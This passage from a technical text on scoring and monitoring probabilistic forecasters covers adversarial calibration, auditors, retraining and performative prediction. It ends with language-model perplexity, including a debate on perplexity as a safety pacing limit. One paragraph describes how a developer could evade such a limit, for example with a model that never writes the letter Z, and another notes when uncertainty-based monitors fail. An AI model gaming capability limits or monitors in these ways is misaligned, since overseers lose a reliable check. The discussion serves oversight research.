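(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (n − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first term is the loss from not knowing which forecaster is best in each stretch, and the other two are the loss from not knowing when the switches occur. With ten forecasters, 10,000 cases, three switches and the best choice of α, the bound is 37 nats.

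For example, suppose the bank's model is right 90%, 70%, 90% and 70% of the time in four successive blocks of 2,500 cases. Each of the ten forecasters gives a constant probability that the model is right, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are among the ten values. The best single forecaster gives 0.8 and has a cumulative log-loss of 5,004 nats, so the ordinary mixture's loss is at least that high. The comparator that switches between 0.9 and 0.7 has a loss of 4,680 nats, so fixed share's loss is at most 4,717 nats.

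The bank has to choose the switching rate α in advance, and a bad choice can raise the bound substantially. In this example, setting α = 0.01 raises it from 37 to 123 nats. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) describes a version that learns the switching rate as it goes. Over 10,000 cases, its log-loss is less than 6 nats above that of the best fixed rate, but its running time grows with the square of the number of cases.

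They also describe Vovk's defence against forecasters that are usually good but sometimes wildly overconfident, which is to blend each forecast with a uniform one. If the uniform forecast has a weight of 1% and there are two outcomes, the loss on any case is at most 5.3 nats, and blending never raises the loss on a case by more than about 0.01 nats.

An opponent can still weaken the fixed-share guarantee by changing tactics often. If the best forecaster changes every ten cases, the bound grows to about 0.56 nats per case, close to the 0.69 nats lost by always predicting 50%.

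### An opponent who reads the forecast

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no forecasting method can stay calibrated on every sequence. In its example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is at most 50%, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher, so a 30% forecast means an 80% chance. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast, so a 90% forecast means a 10% chance. The true chance never equals the forecast, whatever the method. Dawid's theorem that a forecaster must expect to be calibrated still holds, but it concerns outcomes that follow the forecaster's own beliefs, which these do not.

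Dawid's comment on Oakes's paper gave a simpler construction with no randomness in the weather, which V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, restates:

outcome = 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, the observed frequency of rain in each group of days differs from the average forecast by at least 0.5. When the forecast p is below 0.5, it rains and the log-loss is −ln p, which is more than 0.693 nats. Otherwise it stays dry and the log-loss is −ln(1 − p), which is at least 0.693 nats. Any deterministic forecaster therefore has a log-loss of at least 0.693 nats every day.

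The mixture bound still holds in this game. If the class includes a forecaster that always predicts 0.5, the mixture's average loss approaches 0.693 nats from above, so the opponent can force an average loss of 0.693 nats but hardly any more.

Foster and Vohra found a way to be calibrated against such an opponent in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The forecaster draws each forecast at random, and the opponent must choose the outcome without seeing the draw. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) describes Foster's later version of the method, which works roughly as follows.

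Suppose the only allowed forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If one of these already has a good enough record, the forecaster issues it again. Otherwise, there are always two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. For example, if there have been five more rainy days than predicted after forecasts of 45% and five fewer than predicted after forecasts of 55%, the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two.

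If it rains, the excess at 45% grows by 0.55 or the shortfall at 55% shrinks by 0.45, with equal probability, so the total error grows by 0.05 on average. If it stays dry, the excess at 45% shrinks by 0.45 or the shortfall at 55% grows by 0.55, which again adds 0.05 on average. The opponent gains little from either choice, and a finer grid of forecasts reduces that gain. An opponent who saw the coin before choosing could add 0.55 every day.

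The forecaster has to keep refining the grid of allowed forecasts. V'yugin proves that if these forecasts always stay a fixed distance apart, an opponent who knows the probabilities of the forecaster's random draw, but not its result, can repeatedly force a calibration error of at least a quarter of that distance. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) show in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that a forecaster can instead achieve calibration without randomness if it names two nearby probabilities and the tester uses whichever is closer to the outcome.

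Calibration against an opponent also takes many rounds. In the classical bound, the total error after T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so halving the bound on the average error takes eight times as many rounds. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) investigates how far that exponent can fall. Randomising the forecasts does not reduce the log-loss that an opponent can force, because an opponent who chooses each outcome by tossing a fair coin gives every forecaster an average log-loss of at least 0.693 nats.

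### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's forecaster uses no information about the weather except its own record, which it uses to balance its errors, so passing a calibration test in this way shows no skill. Foster and Hart (2023) argue that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. *Proper Calibeating* points out that expertise appears instead in the refinement part of the score. In the earlier example of alternating rain, the constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall but scores badly because its refinement is poor. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* makes the same point with hourly rain records from Pittsburgh, where a forecaster can look calibrated by giving the long-run frequency of rain.

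The problem extends well beyond calibration. Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) surveys results about tests that anyone who knows the true process will pass. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the data can also pass many of these tests. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that such a test has essentially no capacity to reject a strategic forecaster.

*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate and that accepts correct forecasts whenever the source of the data is exchangeable. A bank facing fraudsters can hardly assume exchangeability, but it can compare forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test for comparing two forecasters, one of whom knows the true process. Either the test identifies the informed forecaster, or the two make similar forecasts.

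Foster and Vohra's forecaster adjusts its probabilities in response to its past results. A frozen fraud detector does not, so its calibration is better evidence of knowledge. A recalibration layer that keeps adjusting the detector's probabilities to match past frequencies is closer to Foster and Vohra's method. If the bank uses one, it should probably judge the model by its excess loss and attribute good calibration to the layer.

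### Why a good record says little about the next attack

Real fraudsters have less power than the opponents in these games. They usually see only whether a payment went through and have no control over honest customers, but they do not need every attempt to succeed.

The log is still an accurate record of how the model did on past payments, since the martingale argument given earlier also covers inputs chosen by an opponent. But we can't infer from it how the model will do on the next payment, because an opponent may have sent that payment precisely because the model handles its kind badly.

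Suppose the model has an average loss of 5 nats on one type of payment that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and 0.325 on everything else. The overall average is 0.330 nats, which gives no cause for concern. Fraudsters then discover the weakness, and within a week these payments make up 10% of traffic. The overall average rises to 0.79, although the model and its loss on each type of payment are unchanged.

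An opponent who has found a weakness can exploit it as fast as payments go through, so it would have been badly wrong to assume that the expected loss moves by at most 0.0001 nats per case.

Losses broken down by group are more useful than the average because the bank can use them to predict the average loss under a different mix of inputs. In this example, if the weak type makes up a share s of traffic, the average loss is 0.325 + 4.675s. The bank can therefore calculate before any attack that a share of 10% would more than double its loss. But the opponent may find a weakness that the bank's groups do not capture.

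### Auditors who bet on features

*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) turns scoring by group into a test that the bank can check at any time. The test audits quantile forecasts. A 70% quantile forecast for a shop's sales is a number that sales should stay at or below on 70% of days. The auditor bets on whether sales will stay at or below the forecast, using any features known in advance, such as the day of the week or whether the shop is running a promotion.

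Suppose half of all days, in no predictable order, have promotions, and sales stay within the forecast on 50% of promotion days and 90% of other days. Sales then stay within the forecast on exactly 70% of days overall. An auditor who cannot see the promotions faces fair bets and has no expected profit, however long the record. An auditor who sees them and already knows both frequencies gains about 0.10 nats a day, which turns £1 into £20 in about 30 days.

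Antonov and colleagues prove more generally that an auditor with less information keeps its guarantee against false alarms, but that its capital does not tend to grow if the fault is visible only through features the auditor lacks. Their auditor does not need to know the frequencies in advance. It sets its stake as a weighted sum of the features and adjusts the weights as outcomes arrive, so the weights also indicate where the forecasts are wrong.

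The auditors were first checked for false alarms on 1,000 simulated sales series, using forecasts that were correct by construction. They rejected the forecasts for about 5% of the series, as intended. They were then used to test Chronos-2, the pretrained forecasting model mentioned earlier, on sales from 1,115 stores of the Rossmann chain. For quantiles in the middle of the range, auditors without features rarely found a fault. Those given features for promotions or Saturdays rejected the forecasts far more often.

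None of these data involve an opponent, but the guarantee does not depend on how the inputs arise. It requires only that the forecasts are correct given the auditor's information and that the stakes are fixed before the outcome. The same approach works for a fraud detector's probabilities. In the earlier example where the model gave 0.9 to both easy and hard cases, a challenger who can tell them apart gains 0.054 nats per case and reaches £20 after about 55 cases.

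The number of cases needed to raise an alarm grows much more slowly than the number of groups monitored. As with several challengers, the bank raises the threshold in proportion to the number of auditors, so with 1,000 auditors, one for each group, it rises from £20 to £20,000. In a group where the example model has become overconfident, the alarm then takes about 64 cases instead of 20.

A bigger problem is that each group contains few cases. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, it takes 6,400 payments to collect those 64 cases, and at 0.01% it takes 640,000. Combining features makes the groups even smaller. Twenty yes/no features define about a million groups, which would raise the threshold to £20 million and the delay to about 110 cases per group. Most groups would hardly ever include a payment.

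Antonov and colleagues also tried averaging the capital of auditors who each bet on one feature. A high average shows that the forecasts are wrong with respect to at least one feature, but not which one. They leave finding the faulty features efficiently to future work, partly because the auditors have different information. Using more features did not always lead to more rejections, since an auditor with the single most relevant feature can reach a rejection faster than one that has to learn which features matter.

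### False reports

Opponents may also influence the outcomes recorded in the log by deliberately making false complaints to a bank or false reports to a spam filter. They can target the cases where a lie has the most effect, whereas random errors fall on all kinds of cases.

Reversing the outcome of a case changes its log-loss by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the larger of the two forecast probabilities. The change is 2.2 nats when p is 0.9 and 13.8 nats when p is 0.999999. If the bank clips its probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, a false report can change the total by at most 6.9 nats. If at most 1% of the reports are false, the recorded average is then within 0.07 nats of the correct one, no matter which ones are false. For the example model, which always says 0.9, the recorded average is within 0.022 nats.

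Anytime-valid alarms have no such protection. Ville's inequality applies to forecasts that are right about the recorded outcomes, and a model that is right about fraud may still be wrong about how often it is reported. Three false reports of an error in a row would take a challenger who forecasts 0.7 past £20. False reports can also hide a real failure by recording errors as correct predictions. After an alarm, the bank should therefore check the reports as well as the model.

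Investigators can estimate an upper limit on the share of false reports by verifying a random sample, which they choose after the reports arrive so that nobody knows in advance which ones they will check. If they check 300 and find none false, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that period's reports were false. The bank would have to repeat the check each period, because the people who send false reports can also change their behaviour.

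## Retraining, and predictions that change the outcome

A bank that retrains its fraud detector every month uses twelve versions in a year. The log of forecasts and outcomes is continuous, but it combines results from all twelve. A good average score over the year is evidence that the bank's retraining process works, but weaker evidence about the current version.

### Models and forecasting systems

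Dawid's framework assesses a forecasting system, meaning any procedure that turns past data into the next forecast. His examples include a single fixed probability distribution, a statistical model that re-estimates its parameters after every observation, and a procedure that forecasts with whichever of several models has done best so far. A frozen fraud detector is a system that does not update on outcomes. A detector retrained monthly is a different system, and its score measures the whole system, including the update rule.

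A system can score well even if its parameter estimates are wrong. Dawid gives the example of a sequence of numbers in which every pair is equally correlated, such as readings of a constant temperature from a thermometer with a fixed, unknown error. The average reading never converges to the true temperature, because every reading contains the same error. But the forecasts of the next reading become accurate, and the score depends only on those forecasts.

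A long record therefore supports the claim that the procedure has done well. To conclude that the current version is good, the bank must also assume that its updates usually succeed, and the strength of the evidence for that depends on the number of versions rather than the number of payments. After twelve good versions in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% per update (at 95% confidence, assuming updates fail independently), even if each version handled a million payments.

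A reader cannot tell from the forecasts and outcomes alone whether the model was frozen or retrained, so the bank should record the model's version number with each forecast.

### Test, then train

A system that learns continuously has to score each case before training on it. Its early errors stay in the whole-history average, so the average makes the current model look worse than it is. Gama and colleagues prove that when the data are stationary and the learner approaches the lowest achievable error, this average is at least as high as the error over a long recent window. The early period can be long. In a web-mining problem they describe, a decision tree's accuracy rose quickly at first but took about ten million examples to level off at about 80%.

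The bent-coin forecaster from earlier, which predicts from the share of heads so far, shows the size of the effect for a very simple learner. If 900 of 1,000 tosses are heads, its cumulative log-loss is 328.8 nats, 3.7 more than if it had predicted a 0.9 probability of heads on every toss. If 90 of the first 100 tosses were heads, those 100 tosses account for 2.6 of the 3.7 extra nats.

Larger models take longer to learn. By a standard approximation, each parameter adds about ½ ln n nats to the total loss over n cases. A model with 100 parameters would lose about 460 extra nats over 10,000 cases, or 0.046 per case, although by then its extra loss on a new case is only about 0.005. A bank should include the early losses when it measures how the system has served it, but exclude them, for example with one of the windows described earlier, when it measures how good the model is now.

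Training on a case before scoring it produces the opposite error. If the coin forecaster counts each toss before "forecasting" it, the total falls by 5.2 nats to 323.6. That is lower than the 325.1 nats from forecasting 0.9 every time, the best constant forecast for this sequence. The coin forecaster learns only one number, but a large network that memorises its training cases could bring the total close to zero.

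This kind of leakage can easily happen by accident. A nightly program might retrain the detector on the day's confirmed frauds before a second program computes the day's score with the newest version. Or an engineer might run last year's payments through the new version to give it a longer history, even though it was trained on those payments. The bank can prevent both errors by storing each forecast when the model issues it and never recomputing it.

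### When the version changes

When the bank installs a new version, it can continue the old record, start a new one, or run both versions on the same cases.

Continuing the record after retraining keeps all the evidence about the system but mixes the new version's losses with those of earlier versions. A bad new version raises the whole-history average as slowly as a sudden shift in the data would, and the average doesn't show whether the new version or a change in the cases caused the rise.

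After a reset, the average covers only the new version, but at first it includes too few cases to be precise. The bank also loses the old record's evidence of how hard cases are at this time of year. If it resets every month, it may never collect enough cases from small groups of customers to notice failures in those groups.

Running the versions side by side on the same cases removes the effect of case difficulty. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, suppose the old version gives 0.9 to every case and the new one distinguishes easy from hard, which lowers its average loss by 0.054 nats. The difference between the two versions' losses varies much less than the losses themselves, so the gain reaches two standard errors after about 100 cases. If the bank compared the old version's past cases with the new version's later ones, it would need about 1,000 of each, and conditions might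 still have changed in between.

As with any reference forecaster, the bank should keep both versions' losses as well as the difference between them. The tests described earlier for comparing two forecasters can show whether that difference is more than chance. The bank also has to pay to run both versions. Only one version can decide which payments to block, so the other is scored on outcomes that its own decisions did not affect.

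### Four update rules on nine years of loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared whole update rules instead of single versions. They used 1.35 million loans from June 2007 to December 2018, a fifth of which ended in default. They trained a model based on decision trees on the loans from before 2010, then followed four policies through the nine years from 2010 to 2018:

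- The static policy never changed the model.
- The recalibration policy adjusted the probabilities every year to fit the previous year's outcomes.
- The retraining policy trained a new model every year on the previous three years.
- The triggered policy measured how far the inputs had drifted. It did nothing if the drift was small, recalibrated after moderate drift if calibration had become poor, and retrained after severe drift.

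Rahman and Tabassum set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibration at 1. In the table, ranking is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Volatility is the average change in these two measures from one year to the next.

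| Policy | Ranking | Calibration error | Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly retraining gave the best forecasts. Recalibration corrected the probabilities but could not improve the ranking, and it made performance less steady than leaving the model alone. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible correction fitted to a single year is too sensitive to noise. The triggered policy improved the Brier score a little over half as much as yearly retraining did, at about a quarter of the cost.

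The triggered policy had an unfair advantage, however. According to the description of the method, Rahman and Tabassum set its drift thresholds using the drift observed in the test years, and picked the final settings by their results in those years. (Another passage says that the thresholds came from loans before 2010.) No lender could have chosen that rule in 2010, even if each forecast used only the data available when it was made.

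The advantage in steadiness is also doubtful. Volatility includes improvements as well as declines, and when Rahman and Tabassum counted only declines, yearly retraining did better. They preferred the steadier version of the triggered policy to a variant with one fewer recalibration, although the variant had a lower calibration error (0.026) and a slightly better Brier score. With only nine years of data, the confidence intervals for volatility overlap heavily. The static policy's interval, 0.033 to 0.078, excludes its measured value of 0.032, probably because resampling the years scrambled their order.

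The study also assumes that each year's defaults are known as soon as the year ends. A real lender would have to retrain on older loans, so retraining would probably help less.

### Models that adapt without outcomes

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts its parameters using only the inputs in each new batch, for example to make its predictions on them more confident. This can help when photographs become noisier, but the model can also collapse, assigning every picture to the same class.

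Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues' *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitoring method to models that keep changing after launch. They test whether the average expected loss since launch, with each version evaluated on the data it received, has risen too far above the original model's loss before launch, so an alarm applies to the whole sequence of versions.

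Since there are no outcomes, they flag cases where the model is uncertain. For error rates, their lower bound works roughly like this:

error rate ≥ share of cases flagged now − share flagged before launch although the model was right.

Suppose the monitor now flags 30% of cases, and before launch 8% of all cases were false flags, meaning the monitor flagged them but the model was right. The error rate is then at least about 22%. This holds only if any increase in false flags is no larger than the share of cases where the monitor now misses an error. Adaptation can easily break this condition by making a model more confident. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the flagging threshold after each update, using 1,000 older cases with known outcomes.

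When they added severe noise to photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within the limit. When they deliberately made a model collapse, the monitor detected the collapse soon afterwards. The monitor failed under severe shifts for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, but worked once it used a warning signal other than uncertainty. A bank would not know in advance which signal to use, because checking the assumption requires true outcomes.

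### Change control plans

Medical regulators face the question of model and system when a manufacturer wants to retrain a device already on the market. In the United States, the manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

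In Dawid's terms, the FDA authorises a forecasting system, because the update rule is fixed before anyone sees the data that will trigger it. The FDA's December 2024 version, which the current text replaced, details what such a rule should contain. The manufacturer specifies in advance what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift, and the criteria for accepting a retrained model. It keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a retrained model fails for reasons that cannot be resolved, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the model.

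Recording failures matters because repeated attempts eventually succeed by luck. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The 2024 text also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Without the second comparison, a device could deteriorate in small steps. If each version can be 0.01 nats worse than the last and still pass, twenty updates can leave the device 0.2 nats worse than the original.

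These acceptance tests are holdout tests, so they have the same weakness, which is that future patients may differ from the test data. The 2024 text therefore calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring performance after each update. It allows for automatic updates, even continuous ones, but suggests that manufacturers limit how much these can change the system.

Regulators are still developing the approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them in use.

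### When the warning works

The outcome itself can depend on the forecast. Suppose a hospital model gives a patient a 0.8 risk of a serious complication, and this is correct for patients who receive the usual care. The expected log-loss is 0.50 nats. Staff see the warning and treat the patient, which lowers the true risk to 0.4. The expected log-loss is now

−0.4 ln 0.8 − 0.6 ln 0.2 = 1.05.

The loss has doubled because the warning worked. Out of 100 such patients, 40 have avoided a complication.

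The alarms described earlier would flag this success as a failure. A challenger who forecasts 0.4 gains 0.38 nats per patient and turns £1 into £20 after about eight patients. The alarm is correct in that 0.8 no longer matches the frequency of complications. Dolin and colleagues list changes in clinical practice among the causes of concept shift, and here the model has caused the change.

Retraining can then make things worse. A new version that learns from treated patients will predict a risk of 0.4 for them. In a side-by-side comparison on current patients, its log-loss is 0.67 nats and the old version's is 1.05, so it would pass an acceptance test. But if staff treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 0.5, they will stop treating these patients. The true risk then returns to 0.8, and 40 more patients in every 100 have a complication. The next retraining raises the forecast to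 0.8 again, and the cycle repeats. No forecast can be right under this treatment rule, much as in Oakes's example, where whether it rains depends on the forecast.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They assumed that staff acted on a model's warnings with varying consistency and success, then retrained the model on the altered records. After one retraining, a mortality model with its threshold set to catch 90% of deaths lost between 9% and 39% of specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Because the staff responses were simulated, the results show how large the problem could be, but not how large it is in a typical hospital.

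### Performative and self-fulfilling predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper's framework lets the distribution of the data depend on which model is in use. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that result from its use. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on those data, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, and the stable and optimal models may differ.

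"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. For example, suppose staff treat a share of patients equal to the forecast p, so the true risk is 0.8 − 0.4p. Successive retrainings then give forecasts of 0.8, 0.48, 0.61 and 0.56, before settling near 0.57. The forecasts do not settle under the earlier rule, because its sudden switch at 0.5 makes the data respond too strongly.

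At 0.57 the model is calibrated, but only 57% of patients receive treatment. If the treatment is cheap and harmless, it would be better to treat everyone. Treating everyone under this rule would require a forecast of 1, which has infinite expected log-loss because 60% of treated patients have no complication. The forecast with the lowest log-loss is therefore not the best one for patients.

A self-fulfilling prediction lowers the log-loss by doing harm. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.9 risk of death, when their true risk with treatment is 0.6. If staff treat them, the expected loss is 0.98 nats, and the error soon becomes obvious. If staff consider the patients beyond help and withhold treatment, the risk may rise to 0.9. The expected loss is then 0.325 nats, the same as the example model's in its stable phase.

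*When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model can harm a group of patients while the model continues to rank patients well by risk. The paper also shows that, in its setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes. Stable calibration is therefore not always a good sign in a model meant to guide treatment.

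### Separating a forecast from its effect

The most direct solution is to withhold some forecasts at random. The hospital computes the forecast for every patient but hides it from staff in, say, 5% of cases, and scores the model on those. If the model's forecasts are right for usual care, its expected loss on these cases is still 0.50 nats. Comparing outcomes in the two groups also shows how much the warnings help.

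Withholding forecasts deprives some patients of a useful warning. Among 1,000 high-risk patients, the hospital would withhold 50 forecasts, and about 20 of those 50 patients would have a complication that the warning could have prevented. The hospital would also learn the complication rate under usual care only to within about 11 percentage points. Withholding forecasts is easiest to justify before launch, when nobody yet knows whether the warnings help, or when there isn't enough of the treatment for everyone. Later, the hospital may have to rely on an old estimate of what happens without warnings.

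Comparisons without randomisation are harder to interpret. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022, *Nature Medicine*) studied a sepsis warning system in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, adjusted hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The alert may well have saved lives, but a ward too busy to confirm alerts promptly may also give worse care in other ways.

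Another option is to include the treatment in the forecast. The model gives two probabilities in advance, here 0.8 without treatment and 0.4 with it, and the hospital scores the one that matches what staff did. If they treat the patient, a correct model's expected loss is 0.67 nats, the entropy of an outcome with a 0.4 risk, so it causes no false alarm. The hospital has to record every treatment, and if staff always treat such patients, it never tests the forecast of 0.8. If a few go untreated, weighting them more heavily can help, but, as with loans, only if the records capture everything that influenced the doctors' choice.

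The hospital could also score decisions instead of forecasts. If treatment costs 1 unit and a complication costs 10, the expected cost per patient is 8 units without treatment and 1 + 4 = 5 with it, so the score improves even though the log-loss has doubled. This score is closer to what the hospital cares about, but a rise in costs could also mean that patients have become sicker. To know what the other decision would have cost, the hospital again needs either a randomised group or a model of the treatment.

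A decision score also reveals less about the probabilities. If staff treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.5, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same treatment and the same score. If the model gives one forecast where it should give the other, the hospital might not find out until a shortage forces it to raise the threshold to 0.9.

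## Which probabilities of a language model can be scored

The fraud detector and the hospital model both give a probability for an event, and the event later happens or doesn't. A chatbot usually produces only text. If a customer asks whether the bank charges a fee for payments abroad and the chatbot answers "no", the log contains the answer but no probability that it is right. To compute a running log-loss, an engineer could use the probabilities the model computes for each next word, a confidence attached to a whole answer, or forecasts of real events.

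### Perplexity

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An engineer can also feed it an existing text and look up the probability it gave to each token that came next. The average log-loss over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The example model's 0.325 nats would be a perplexity of 1.38. On the same tokens, perplexity and log-loss always rank models in the same order.

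Scoring a text token by token follows the prequential loop exactly, and each outcome is available immediately. But the outcome is only the next token, and a model that predicts tokens well may still answer questions incorrectly.

Perplexity on users' text measures how unfamiliar the wording is to the model. It may rise if customers start writing in Welsh, even if the answers are as good as before. It can also stay flat while the answers get worse. If the bank introduces a fee for payments abroad, customers will ask about these payments in the same words as before, but a chatbot that learned the old terms will now be wrong. Perplexity on users' text therefore has the same weakness as other monitors that don't use outcomes.

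On text the model wrote itself, log-loss measures how sure the model was of its wording. In the simplest setup, the program draws each token at random using the probabilities the model has just computed, as in Dawid and Vovk's collusion example. Those probabilities are then correct by construction, so a calibration test will reject them only at its usual false-alarm rate, no matter how many false statements the text contains.

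A fluent false answer can therefore have a very low loss. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and each of the other six tokens, including the full stop, 0.95. The average loss is 0.117 nats, a perplexity of 1.12. The correct answer "That would be Canberra." has a less common opening. If its five tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, its perplexity is 3.1. A mistake affects the average even less in a longer answer. If the model gives a wrong dose a probability of 0.1, the dose adds only 0.012 nats to the average over 200 tokens of medical advice.

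*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, even when the outcome is a correct answer. This is because a more confident model also has to be accurate enough to justify its confidence. On questions with two possible answers, a model that gives its answers a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has a perplexity of 1.84. A model that gives its answers a probability of 0.99 has to be right 87% of the time to match that. If it is right 80% of the time, its perplexity is 2.53, a worse score even though it makes fewer mistakes than the first model.

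### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity as a common measure of progress in AI, both to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The argument relies on the equivalence between prediction and compression described earlier.

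Pachocki also published figures for OpenAI's base models, which have been trained only to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out part of OpenAI's own code. The average log-loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

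Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks.

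Kaplan supported the first objection with scores from Anthropic's measure of overall capability. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) lists them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the effect for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same base perplexity, capability rose over time about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%).

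This objection also applies to monitoring. Customers use the fully trained chatbot, so the base model's loss is poor evidence of how well the chatbot answers them.

Comparing model families is a problem for monitoring too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 250 nats on the same page. If one tokenizer divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the perplexities are 2.72 and 3.49, although both models gave the page the same probability. A bank that changes supplier should therefore compare the loss per character. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that even the two companies' curves can be compared only by shape, because each company measured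 loss on its own data and in its own units.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises several difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. One is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Monitoring has the same difficulty, since nobody knows the entropy of the text. Another difficulty is that perplexity is far removed from evaluations people can act on. A bank that sees log-loss rise by 0.02 nats per token cannot tell from that how many more customers are getting wrong answers.

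Larsen and colleagues also show how a developer could cheat. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, and so would stay above any limit. They expect auditors to notice this trick but think they might miss subtler ones. In monitoring, a supplier has the opposite incentive, to make its loss look low, so it should not choose the test texts.

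Other objections apply only to a limit. Larsen and colleagues worry that developers would keep finding better training methods during the limit and then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They still favour the proposal as part of a wider agreement.

### Confidence that an answer is right

A model's confidence in its whole answer fits the prequential loop better, provided somebody can check whether the answer is correct, which is the event being scored. This confidence may appear in the model's output ("I am 80% sure"). An engineer can also derive it, for instance by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree, or by reading the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question. A chatbot that outputs 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is equivalent to the example model, so the earlier tests apply to it.

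But the resulting log-loss measures only the quality of the confidence, so a chatbot can score well even if most of its answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot reports a 2% chance of being right for every answer and is right 2% of the time. Its log-loss is 0.098 nats, much better than the example model's 0.325, although it is useless to customers. An engineer should therefore report accuracy next to the log-loss.

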